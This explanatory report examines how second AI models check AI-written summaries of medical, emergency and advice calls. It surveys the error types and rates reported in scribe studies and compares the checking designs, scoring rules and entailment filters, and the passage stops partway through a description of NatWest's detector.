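# Using a second AI model to check AI summaries of high-stakes calls: what it catches and how it fails

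## What is a validation agent, and where does it sit between a call and its summary?

A validation agent, or checker, is an AI model that compares an AI-written summary of a recorded conversation with the transcript and returns a verdict on whether the summary is right. The model that writes the summary is the summariser. The checker may use a single model query or a chain of several. This report covers its use on high-stakes calls, which are telephone or video conversations where someone who did not hear the call will make later decisions based on the written record. Examples include medical consultations, emergency and helpline calls, and calls about debt or insurance.

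Most checkers are LLM judges, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots) instructed to assess another model's output. The simplest design, the single-pass judge, takes the transcript, the whole summary and one set of instructions, or prompt, and gives one overall verdict. Other designs break the summary into pieces and check them one at a time. A validation agent needs only a task and an output that a person or another program can use. It can be called an agent even if it has no tools or freedom of action.

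### An invented consultation

The following call is invented, and later sections return to it. A woman rings a nurse advice line about pain in her abdomen. She mentions that penicillin gives her a rash and that her husband takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The nurse says she cannot examine the woman by phone. She suggests ibuprofen but withdraws the suggestion before the call ends. The summariser then produces this note: "Takes warfarin. Abdomen soft on examination. Advised ibuprofen."

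| In the summary | In the call | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Takes warfarin" | The caller's husband takes it | Wrong person |
| "Abdomen soft on examination" | The nurse said she could not examine the caller | Invented examination |
| "Advised ibuprofen" | The nurse suggested ibuprofen, then withdrew the suggestion | Withdrawn advice recorded as given |
| Nothing | Penicillin gives the caller a rash | Missing allergy |

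Each sentence of the note is one claim, a statement small enough to be true or false by itself. Sentences in real notes usually contain several claims. For example, "Advised ibuprofen 400 mg three times a day" includes a drug, a dose and a frequency, and any one of them could be wrong while the others are right.

All three claims in the invented note are unsupported statements, meaning that the summary adds or alters something in a way the call does not support. Research papers also use the terms "hallucination" and "commission" for this. The penicillin reaction is an omission, meaning that the call established it and the summary should record it but does not. A summary is expected to leave out minor details, such as a remark about the weather, so those do not count as omissions.

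The errors differ in how they relate to the transcript. The words "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" both occur in it, so a simple search would seem to confirm two false claims. Nothing in the transcript supports the soft abdomen. The penicillin reaction appears only in the transcript, so a checker that works through the summary line by line would miss it. The errors are also more harmful together. A doctor reading this record would read that a nurse had recommended ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding, and would find no warning against prescribing penicillin.

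### From the audio to the record

The chain starts with the audio recording, which captures the words, tone, pauses and overlapping speech, but not what the nurse had on her screen.

Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text and loses most of the tone, so a hesitant "yes" and a firm one become the same word. The text is also a best guess. The software can produce several candidate wordings for one stretch of sound, but it usually passes on only the top one. *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) used ten candidates for each utterance, because the top one was not always the most accurate for their purpose. The paper comes from engineers at Infinitus, a company that automates calls to American health insurers, in which a misheard name or reference number spoils the result.

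Next, speaker labelling (diarisation) divides the text into turns and assigns each turn to a voice. This is easy if the telephone system recorded the two ends of the line separately, but on a single mixed recording the software has to tell the voices apart. Even perfect labels show only who spoke, not whom a sentence is about. They would correctly assign the remark about warfarin to the caller, but they wouldn't show that the warfarin is her husband's.

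The labelled text is the transcript, and from here on it stands in for the call. The summariser receives it with a prompt specifying the summary's format and content, and sometimes with other records. Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) describes a British debt-advice project in which the AI drafted letters to clients from call transcripts, customer-database records, an example letter and regulatory guidelines. Using several sources complicates checking, because a letter might correctly state a figure from the customer file that nobody mentioned on the phone, and a checker with only the transcript would have reason to flag it.

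The validation agent then receives the summary and the transcript, normally without the audio, so it can check the summary only against the transcript, not against the call itself. If the speech recogniser had dropped the words "my husband" from the remark about warfarin, the false claim could have matched the transcript perfectly. Qamar and colleagues identify transcript errors as a major source of wrong verdicts in their own system, including approvals of incorrect values. A summary that accurately records a nurse's bad advice should also pass, because the agent checks the accuracy of the summary, not the quality of the advice.

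The verdict may be a yes or no, a score, or a list of doubtful claims with the relevant transcript passages. The organisation decides what happens next. A summary that passes can go straight into the record, while one that fails can go to a person, as at Infinitus, where a human reviewer corrects every value that the software does not approve.

Software can also attempt the repair. *Hardening The Shell*, by Tortus, a company that makes note-taking software for clinicians, describes a loop in which a set of verifiers locates an unsupported passage, the system deletes or edits it, and the same verifiers test the result. In the fastest mode, the system only deletes. If that mode worked perfectly on the invented note, it would remove all three false sentences, leaving the note empty and the penicillin reaction still unrecorded.

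### Who summarises calls, and who documents a check

Emergency services have taken up the technology quickly. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reported in December 2026 that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI of some kind, based on answers from 740 emergency communications workers. Some centres use it to summarize calls. In Highlands County, Florida, which takes more than 50,000 emergency calls a year, dispatchers copy AI call summaries into the dispatch system, according to *Highlands County Sheriff’s Office*, a customer story from Motorola Solutions, which sells the software. Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* reports that in this New York county a human still writes the messages to responders, and the county stores the recording, the call-taker's notes and the AI transcript separately so that staff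 can compare them. The London Ambulance Service (2025) has tried out software that turns telephone assessments in its 999 control room into structured medical notes, which the paramedic who took the call checks and approves.

Helplines and advice services work in much the same way. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a one-click, three-paragraph summary in Aselo, a contact-centre system for crisis helplines. Counsellors can edit the summary, and in the beta test they often used it largely unchanged. The published timings from that test are for text chats. Tech Matters used LLM judges, but to compare four styles of summary at the prototype stage. At the Money Advice Trust, advisers rated 561 AI-written letters over two pilots. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, mentions "strong guardrails" without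 describing them and concludes that people must always review the output.

None of these organisations has published a description of a second model that checks each summary before anyone uses it. Some may run one without mentioning it, but the published evidence suggests that the usual safeguard is the person who took the call.

Documented automated checks exist at different points in the chain. Infinitus comes closest to a true gate on telephone calls. Its software reviews what an earlier stage extracted from a call and either approves it or passes it to a person. Qamar and colleagues tested the method on calls from a collection of 9,456 made in 2024. The software reviews separate values, such as a group number or an agent's name, which are far easier to mark right or wrong than a paragraph of prose. Tortus checks prose, but in notes of medical consultations generally, not phone calls in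 particular. The company tested its correction loop on more than 150,000 consultations in "shadow" mode, meaning the loop ran in the background while clinicians still received the uncorrected notes.

Contact centres can also buy a tool that measures a summariser's overall quality instead of checking every summary. In Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation*, LLM judges score summaries for accuracy, completeness and adherence to instructions, and process hundreds of conversations in 20 to 30 minutes. The customer runs them on a random sample of live traffic or a chosen test set, and can use the scores to compare summarisers or see whether quality has slipped since last month. Faulty summaries outside the sample go undetected. Google advises customers to audit a small sample of the scores by hand.

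The British government plans to combine automated monitoring with human review. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the ministry responsible for housing and local councils (MHCLG) announces continuous automated evaluation of a tool that drafts case notes from conversations with residents. Under the ministry's plan, an officer must also review everything the AI writes before it enters a case record.

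### Where the idea comes from

Validation agents grew out of research on news summaries. For years researchers graded summarisers mainly by counting the words that a machine's summary shared with a human-written one, but a summary can score well on this count and still get the facts wrong. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) made this criticism and backed it with a manual review of 200 machine-written summaries, 60 of which contradicted or misstated their article. In the same year Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a model to do the checking. They altered sentences from source documents according to fixed rules, and the model learned to spot the altered sentences and mark the conflicting words. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*,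 used software to answer the same questions from the summary and from the source, then compare the answers. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise short stories and articles and to write critiques of the summaries rather than score them. People given the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, though they still made the final judgement themselves. The researchers also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they did not describe.

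### How to score a checker

Measuring how well a checker works requires labels, made by people or by a documented procedure, that mark which summaries or claims are faulty. Those labels depend on rules that somebody has to choose. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, converted older human ratings into yes-or-no labels. In one collection, three annotators had judged each sentence, and a summary counted as consistent only if a majority had approved every sentence. In another, a summary counted as consistent only if every expert had given it five out of five. One person's doubt was therefore enough to fail a summary under the second rule but not under the first. Annotators could split on a claim like "advised ibuprofen," since the nurse did suggest ibuprofen for part of the call.

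Suppose an answer key covers 100 summaries, 20 of them faulty and 80 correct. A checker flags 12 of the faulty summaries and 8 of the correct ones. Its detection rate, the share of faulty items that it flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of correct items passed:

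balanced accuracy = (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that passed every summary without reading it would be right 80 times out of 100. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Whether we count summaries or claims matters as much as the formula. If a checker flags the invented consultation note only because of the soft abdomen, it has detected one faulty summary out of one, but only one unsupported claim out of three, and it has missed the omission. A reviewer who corrects only the flagged sentence will file a note that still contains the warfarin and the ibuprofen.

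An escaped error is an error in a summary that the checker has passed. In the example of 100 summaries, the checker passes 80, of which 8 are faulty, so one in ten passed summaries contains an error. That rate depends on the summariser as well as the checker. If 50 of the 100 summaries had been faulty, a checker with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have passed 20 faulty summaries and 45 correct ones, and nearly a third of the passed summaries would have contained an error.

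## What do AI summaries of calls get wrong, and how often?

Unlike a news article, a phone call hasn't been edited to put the facts in order and remove the ones that turned out to be wrong. A caller may mention a pain in the second minute and say how long she has had it in the ninth, and the summariser has to connect the two. People also correct themselves, and the transcript keeps both versions. In the invented consultation, the transcript still includes the nurse's suggestion of ibuprofen, which she later withdrew. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI note-taking software for clinicians, lists among the software's known faults that a draft may keep a statement the speaker has since corrected.

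The summariser also has to work out who "I", "you" and "he" refer to. The speakers know who "he" is, but several turns may have passed since either of them named him. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had seen drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. One draft included a discussion of somebody else's chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room to talk about them.

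Phone calls seem to be harder for AI to summarize than meetings in person. The general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* used a scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and found that its summaries tended to be worse for phone calls and when extra people took part. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four staged consultations to six scribes and added interruptions and other voices. These affected accuracy, and no scribe was consistently free of errors.

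### Ten types of error

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of ten error types specific to conversation. Five concern the speakers and the order of their turns, and five concern the content of a single turn. The table illustrates each type using the nurse's call. Some examples come from the invented note, and the others are errors a different bad note might have contained.

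| Error type | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | "Nurse advised against ibuprofen, then suggested it" |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | No mention that the nurse withdrew the ibuprofen |
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps the speakers | "Caller suggested ibuprofen" |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar | Calls the nurse "she" only because of the job |
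| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what somebody said as established fact | "Allergic to penicillin" for "reports a rash with penicillin" |
| Wrong linking | Connects the wrong details | "Takes warfarin", which her husband takes |
| Changed meaning | Alters a phrase so that the sense changes | The rash becomes a "severe reaction" |
| Extrinsic conversation | Reports something that nobody said | "Abdomen soft on examination" |
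| Extrinsic context | Adds an explanation from outside the call | "Husband takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat" |
| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all | No mention of the penicillin rash |

"Advised ibuprofen" does not fit this list well, because the error comes from leaving out the turn that cancelled the suggestion. An annotator would probably record this as an omission, even though the summary gives a false instruction.

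Whether viewpoint distortion counts as an error depends on how the summary is used. Ramnath and colleagues consider it acceptable in casual conversation but a problem when, for example, a customer is talking to a bank. A debt adviser's record that a client "has paid the arrears" could lead to a different decision than a record that she "says she has paid the arrears".

Human annotators then looked for all ten errors in 192 summaries. They found at least one unsupported statement in 70.3% of them, not counting viewpoint distortion, which appeared in 20.8%. Unsupported statements about the content of a turn appeared in 62% of summaries, and unsupported statements about speakers or order appeared in 24%. The summariser missed at least one turn in 29.7% of summaries, most often from the middle of the conversation. Statements with no source in the conversation usually came at the end of the summary,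 where the summariser tended to add a closing comment. Some detail was missing from 73.4% of summaries, but the researchers call this standard unrealistically strict.

These figures don't transfer directly to calls. The conversations were typed chats of 4 to 20 turns between a person and an AI assistant, and the summariser was Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. The chats needed no speech recognition and had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", which may be why the annotators found no case of speaker identity bias. LLM judges did only moderately well at finding the errors.

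### Newer models leave out less

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including 300 medical consultations and 300 customer-service exchanges. It measured completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary includes, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports.

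On the medical consultations, GPT-4o included 73.7% of the key facts and the newer GPT-5 included 91.2%, but both scored 96.5% for faithfulness. In the customer-service results, completeness rose from 80.2% to 91.1%, while faithfulness barely changed. Across the whole study, models that reason at length before answering were better at picking out what mattered, but no better, and sometimes worse, at avoiding unsupported statements.

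The summaries in the study averaged about 22 facts each, so a faithfulness score of 96.5% would mean roughly three unsupported facts for every four summaries. The true number could be lower, because another AI model did the grading. Its balanced accuracy against human labels was 87%, and when nearly all the facts are correct, even a few false alarms can make up a large part of the measured error rate.

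Unusual calls cause other errors. *FECT* (2025), a paper on contact centres, describes a recording that contained only a voicemail. When asked what the customer had called about, a model answered "the management system". The researchers suspect that such recordings are unlike most of the models' training data.

### One medical note in three

The most detailed count of errors in commercial products is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three AI medical scribes, which produced 565 notes. The study comes from Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI output and so stands to gain if buyers worry about errors. The researchers counted the errors without using any Composo product, and they published their prompts and all their findings, but not the notes or the names of the scribes.

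None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57, British doctors talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American appointments. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One scribe was given the transcripts and produced two versions of each note, while the other two were given audio.

To find as many possible errors as they could, the researchers first had a model, Claude Opus 5, check every note twelve times. In eleven of the passes it looked for one particular fault, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 suspected errors and rated the importance of each. The researchers dropped the least important, which left 5,898.

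Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, two models from different companies, then checked the remaining suspected errors. Each model read the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute the suspected error if it could defensibly do so. An error counted as verified if both models upheld it, and a third model decided if they disagreed. This left 618 findings. Several describe the same mistake because the twelve passes overlapped, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

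Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified error. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and some of the errors were invented names, sexes and dates that a clinic's own computer system might have supplied correctly. Without those kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. Notes on the scenarios with planted details had verified errors less often (18.3%) than notes on the British recordings (43.4%), so the planted details did not inflate the overall rate.

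Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the samples also included 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. Either the panel rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever has been flagged. If the panel rejected real errors, the 31.3% figure is too low, and the count does rise steeply when the reviewing model is given more lenient instructions. The study also did not include doctors' own notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether the scribes do better or worse than doctors.

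### Examinations that never happened

The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

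The next largest group, with 93 findings, was invented identity. One scribe recorded a patient's name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because it could not make out the real name. In such cases, the scribe filled a gap with something specific when it could have left it blank.

The study found errors much like the invented note's "abdomen soft on examination". Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations in which nobody could have examined the patient. On one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical-examination section, which described the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues traced 42 findings of this type to ten consultations. They give no rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations took place remotely. The same weakness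 appeared in ordinary practice, where almost all the general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly.

The study also includes a real case like the withdrawn ibuprofen. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately took it back, saying "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". This was the only group of findings that the researchers could not fit into their classification, which they had based on published lists of scribe errors. All 11 findings in the group came from one consultation, though two different scribes made the mistake. The case shows that the error happens in commercial products, but one conversation is not enough to estimate how often.

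A related but more widespread error is recording a planned investigation as already done, which appeared in 32 findings from 11 consultations. In one example, the note recorded a heart tracing (ECG) as done when reception had yet to book it.

### How much goes missing

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings in the study. Human reviewers have reported much higher shares.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had people read out scripts based on 11 real appointments while one of two commercial AI scribes generated notes. Trainee doctors found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

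*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on transcripts of 14 simulated appointments and found an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86.3% of them omissions. The model wrote three notes from each transcript, and only 53% of the expected details were correct in all three, so it was making different mistakes each time. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used the same appointments to test five digital scribes. On average, a note left out or got wrong 26.3% of the key details, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.

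Much of the gap between 23% and these figures probably comes from different ways of counting errors. Kernberg and Anderson started from a list of everything a good note should contain, so each missing item counted as an error. Fox and colleagues' panel could dismiss an omission if it judged the fact unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. It upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications.

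The results are much closer if we count notes with errors instead of individual errors. At least one verified omission appeared in 15.4% of the notes from the three scribes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of their own draft notes. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that was misattributed or did not belong there in 9.3%.

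This is the only one of these studies to use appointments with real patients, but its rates could easily be too low. The physicians had volunteered to try the software, and they judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the appointment. If a physician had forgotten a detail, they would not have counted its absence from the note.

### Which errors matter most

The physicians in the pilot also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 for negligible to 5 for serious and imminent. Most errors scored between 1 and 3, but 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error that scored 4 or 5.

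The type of error was a poor guide to its severity. Invented advice about substance abuse scored 0 in one note, while an invented instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain scored 4 in another. Listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's scored 2 in one draft. The same mistake with the husband's warfarin in the invented consultation would surely have scored higher, because warfarin affects which painkillers a doctor can safely prescribe and how dangerous a fall might be.

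The worst errors change what the next person does. Anderson and colleagues found 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death. Nine involved omissions and five involved medication. They judged that one of the 13 carried a risk of death. In that case, the doctor had decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis to hospital immediately and start a named antibiotic. The note covered every topic in the plan, but it said the doctor would consider admission and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

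Recording a plan as a completed action has a similar effect. A doctor who reads that the patient has had an ECG has no reason to order one.

Some errors are also easier for a reader to notice than others. One scribe in the study by Fox and colleagues recorded a patient's temperature as 13.7°C, which any clinician would recognise as impossible. Omissions are harder to spot because, as Biro and colleagues explain, the reviewer has to remember what is missing, whereas a false statement is on the page. Someone who was not on the call has nothing to remember, so a note that leaves out the penicillin reaction looks to them like the note of a patient with no allergies.

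Severity ratings from clinics may not suit other types of call. In one consultation, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the clinician had given that advice themselves. That mistake might do little harm in a clinic, but it could decide a dispute if a debt adviser or insurer later relied on the record to prove what a customer was told.

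## How does a checker decide whether a summary is right?

### One prompt for the whole summary

A single-pass judge checks the whole summary in one answer, and its output depends on how the prompt is worded. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes two versions of the prompt. In one, the model must list every fact in the summary that it cannot verify from the text. In the other, it must first break the summary into statements and then, in the same answer, decide whether the text contradicts each statement or simply fails to support it.

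Some prompts require much less. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), the judges had to quote the faulty words and give a reason, but only for the first fault they found. On the invented note, such a judge might quote "Takes warfarin" and explain that the husband takes it. That is enough to fail the note but not to correct it, because the answer leaves out the faults involving the abdomen and the ibuprofen.

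Asking for one verdict on the whole summary takes the least computation of any way to use a large language model as a checker, since the model reads the transcript only once. The reader gets the verdict and usually a short explanation, which may quote the call. This design is most likely to miss one wrong detail in a long, otherwise correct summary, because a single verdict has to cover everything.

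People also miss unfaithful sentences when they judge a summary as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked at summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful overall, but that contained at least one sentence that five LLM judges had all flagged. A reviewer rechecked 78 of these sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful to the source. The study tested people's overall verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence about single-pass judges.

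### One claim at a time

The main alternative is to check each claim separately. For the warfarin in the invented note, the procedure would go like this:

1. Split the note into claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. "Takes warfarin" becomes "The caller takes warfarin".
2. Search the transcript for the turns that bear on the claim. The search returns the caller's remark about her husband.
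3. Give a model the claim and those turns, and ask whether the turns support it. They don't.
4. Combine the verdicts on all the claims into one verdict on the note.

Splitting text into claims needs its own rules. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses a prompt to split up what an AI tells patients about their hospital discharge. The prompt treats "take metoprolol 100 mg once a day" and "don't stop it suddenly" as two claims, even when they share a sentence. It excludes reassurance and small talk, and it requires an exact quotation of the words behind each claim so a reader can trace the claim back.

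Models seem to split text into claims reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 written answers. One claim changed the meaning of the original, and the model had missed three others. Clinical notes may be harder to split, because their sentences often leave out the subject. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to stop and report the problem if a sentence still has several reasonable meanings. The designer must then decide how to handle these sentences, because a checker that silently drops them lets them through unchecked.

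The search in step 2 is a weak point because it can miss a correction. For the claim "The nurse advised ibuprofen", it will find the turn in which the nurse suggested the drug. If she later said "actually, leave that for now", the search may not return that turn, because it shares no important word with the claim. The judge would then get only the suggestion and pass the claim. Longer passages help to some extent. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks claims against written sources, passages of fewer than five sentences gave worse results and 15 sentences worked best. In a call, though, a passage of that length can still miss a correction made ten minutes later.

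The checker can avoid the search by giving the judge the whole transcript every time, but this costs more. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, checking clinical notes written from synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Their system used four queries to extract claims (one per section of the note), four to verify them, and four to check completeness and whether the sections fitted together. It used one more query to classify each unsupported claim. When GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, one round of checking took 13.4 queries on average. The total cost was about 12 cents per note, and checking accounted for 91% of it.

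The reader gets a list of claims with a verdict on each. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* describes an evaluator for contact-centre calls that breaks the summary into points and gives each one a true-or-false verdict with a written justification. It also gives the summary an overall accuracy percentage. In Google's example, the evaluator marks the point "The customer asks about a $30 credit" as false and explains that the customer mentioned $10. The justification doesn't say where in the call the customer mentioned $10, so a reviewer who doubted it would have to search the transcript.

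Google Cloud also gives separate scores for adherence and completeness. For adherence, a model turns the customer's instructions for the summary into questions, such as whether the summary names the product being returned, and then answers them. Google warns that the model may not judge grammatical instructions accurately. For completeness, the model draws up questions from both the transcript and the instructions. This is a form of fact listing, and it can catch omissions that claim-by-claim checking misses, such as the penicillin reaction.

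Claim-by-claim checking can also miss errors in how claims relate to each other. Suppose the note had said "Nurse advised against ibuprofen, then suggested it". A checker would split this into "The nurse advised against ibuprofen" and "The nurse suggested ibuprofen", find both true, and miss that they happened in the opposite order.

### From many verdicts to one

The strictest way to combine the verdicts is to fail the summary if any claim fails. For example, *VeriSim* (2026), a system that simulates patients to test medical AI, rejects a simulated patient's whole reply and generates another if even one claim is fabricated.

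The trouble is that small error rates add up. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, all correct, and the checker has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so it will flag a third of all perfect summaries. In practice the errors may not be independent. One garbled passage in the transcript could cause several false alarms in the same summary, which would concentrate them in fewer summaries.

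A more lenient rule reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The table adds a second case, in which one of the 20 claims is false and the checker has an 80% chance of flagging it. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| The checker flags the summary if | Clean summaries flagged | Summaries with one false claim flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim fails | 33% | 86% |
| At least two claims fail | 6% | 27% |
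| Fewer than 90% of claims pass | 0.7% | 4% |

The 86% slightly overstates how well the checker performs. In about 6% of cases, it misses the false claim and flags the summary because of a correct one, so the reviewer will look in the wrong place. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which tests models on deciding insurance claims by applying a series of rules, also reports correct results that hide errors. Across the models tested, 48% to 67% of cases had the right final decision despite at least one wrong judgement. One model, Kimi-K2.6, judged 89.31% of the individual rules correctly but got every applicable rule right in only 14.68% of cases.

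The rule a checker uses to reach a decision can matter more than the model it uses. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined software that checks whether citations are real by looking them up in several databases. Changing the rule for combining the results, while keeping the same databases and matching method, changed the false-alarm rate about 15-fold. The rate was higher when the software flagged any citation missing from even one database.

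A percentage rule treats all claims as equally important. A note with 20 claims would still be 95% correct if its only error were a false "Takes warfarin". Fatehi and colleagues therefore combined two rules: at least 90% of claims had to pass, and none could contain a critical error. The second rule catches the warfarin error only if the model that rates severity classifies it as critical. The 90% rule also ignored unsupported claims that a model classified as ordinary documentation habits, such as noting that a symptom is absent. If a model classified "abdomen soft" this way, the rule could ignore a finding from an examination that never happened.

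Choosing the scoring rule that best matches human verdicts tends to favour leniency. If one of three sentences is false, the strict rule gives the summary 0 and an average gives it 0.67. Zhang and colleagues compared both rules with people's overall labels on four test collections. The average matched the labels more closely for all five judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. A single mistake by the judge also affects the strict rule more, which could have produced the same pattern. The researchers checked samples by hand and concluded that the judges were accurate enough to rule this out.

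*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) makes the general point that wrongly rejecting a claim leads to a retry or a second look, whereas wrongly passing one sends out an error marked as approved. For high-stakes calls, that favours the strict rule, provided somebody has time to review the extra third of clean summaries it flags.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is a smaller, specialised model that estimates whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. When it checks a summary, the first text is a passage from the transcript and the second is a claim from the summary. "My husband takes warfarin" does not imply "The caller takes warfarin", so the model should give that pair a low entailment score.

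These models need little computing power. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, ran one on an ordinary laptop, where it scored about four texts a second. But it did little better than guessing on whole summaries. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen faulty summary a worse score than a randomly chosen faithful one was 0.567, where guessing would give 0.5.

Part of the problem was that the model saw only the first 800 characters of each source document, about a minute of speech if it had been a call, and the typical document was more than four times as long. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the score to 0.629. Doubling it again lowered the score to 0.577, because the text was longer than the model was configured to handle. The best result, 0.683, came from cutting the document into pieces, comparing every sentence of the summary with every piece,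 and averaging the sentence scores. This took about twenty times as many comparisons. Using the lowest sentence score, which is closer to the strict rule than the average is, gave 0.633.

For each summary sentence, Faujdar and Kadvani kept the highest score from any piece of the document. On a call, this method would miss advice that is later withdrawn. The passage in which the nurse suggests ibuprofen supports the claim, and no later passage can lower the score. The reader would get a number and perhaps the best-matching passage, but no explanation.

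Entailment models are more useful as a first filter. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, the entailment model passed a claim only when it was more than 99% confident that a source supported it, and a large language model judged the rest. The filter settled about 40% of the claims, and overall accuracy was slightly higher than with the language model alone (94.0% against 93.3% on claims about Wikipedia articles, and 86.2% against 85.9% on scientific claims).

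The filter's mistakes matter, though, because no second model checks the claims it passes. Its confident verdicts were right 98.5% of the time on the Wikipedia claims and 90.1% of the time on the scientific claims, where about 11 of the 111 claims it passed were unsupported. The threshold had to be high because accuracy on the Wikipedia claims fell to 68% when the model's confidence was between 90% and 95%. None of these tests used conversation, so an organisation would have to find its own threshold for call transcripts.

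*Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to dialogue. Its system extracts facts from conversations and stores them as entries for an AI assistant to remember. It matches each entry to the most relevant turn and runs an entailment model on the pair. It splits an entry into separate facts only if the entry fails, which avoids most of the splitting. A language model then corrects or discards the facts that fail again. The check improved the accuracy of the stored entries modestly, from 93.4% without it to 94.7% with it. An entry needs support from only one turn, so "The nurse advised ibuprofen" could still pass.

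### Exact rules and the detector at NatWest

Ordinary code can check some details without a language model. It extracts the numbers, dates and names from the summary and looks for each in the transcript. If the nurse had mentioned 200 mg of ibuprofen and the summary gave 400 mg, the code would find no 400 in the transcript and flag the dose. The check takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time and shows the reader which value has no match.

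Rules that only match values can't detect when a matching value belongs to the wrong person or was no longer valid by the end of the call. The invented note contains no numbers, dates or people's names, so these rules would have nothing to check. Adding drug names to the rules wouldn't help, since both drugs would match.

The British bank NatWest combines rules with entailment. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOSUMM*, describe how the bank summarises phone calls and meetings between customers and financial advisers, about 12,000 a month. Its detector, DreamCatcher, has four layers:

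- The first extracts 18 types of detail from the summary, including people, dates and sums of money, and compares them with those in the transcript. It allows approximate matches except for numbers.
- The second takes sentences with mismatched details and finds the parts of the transcript closest to them in meaning.
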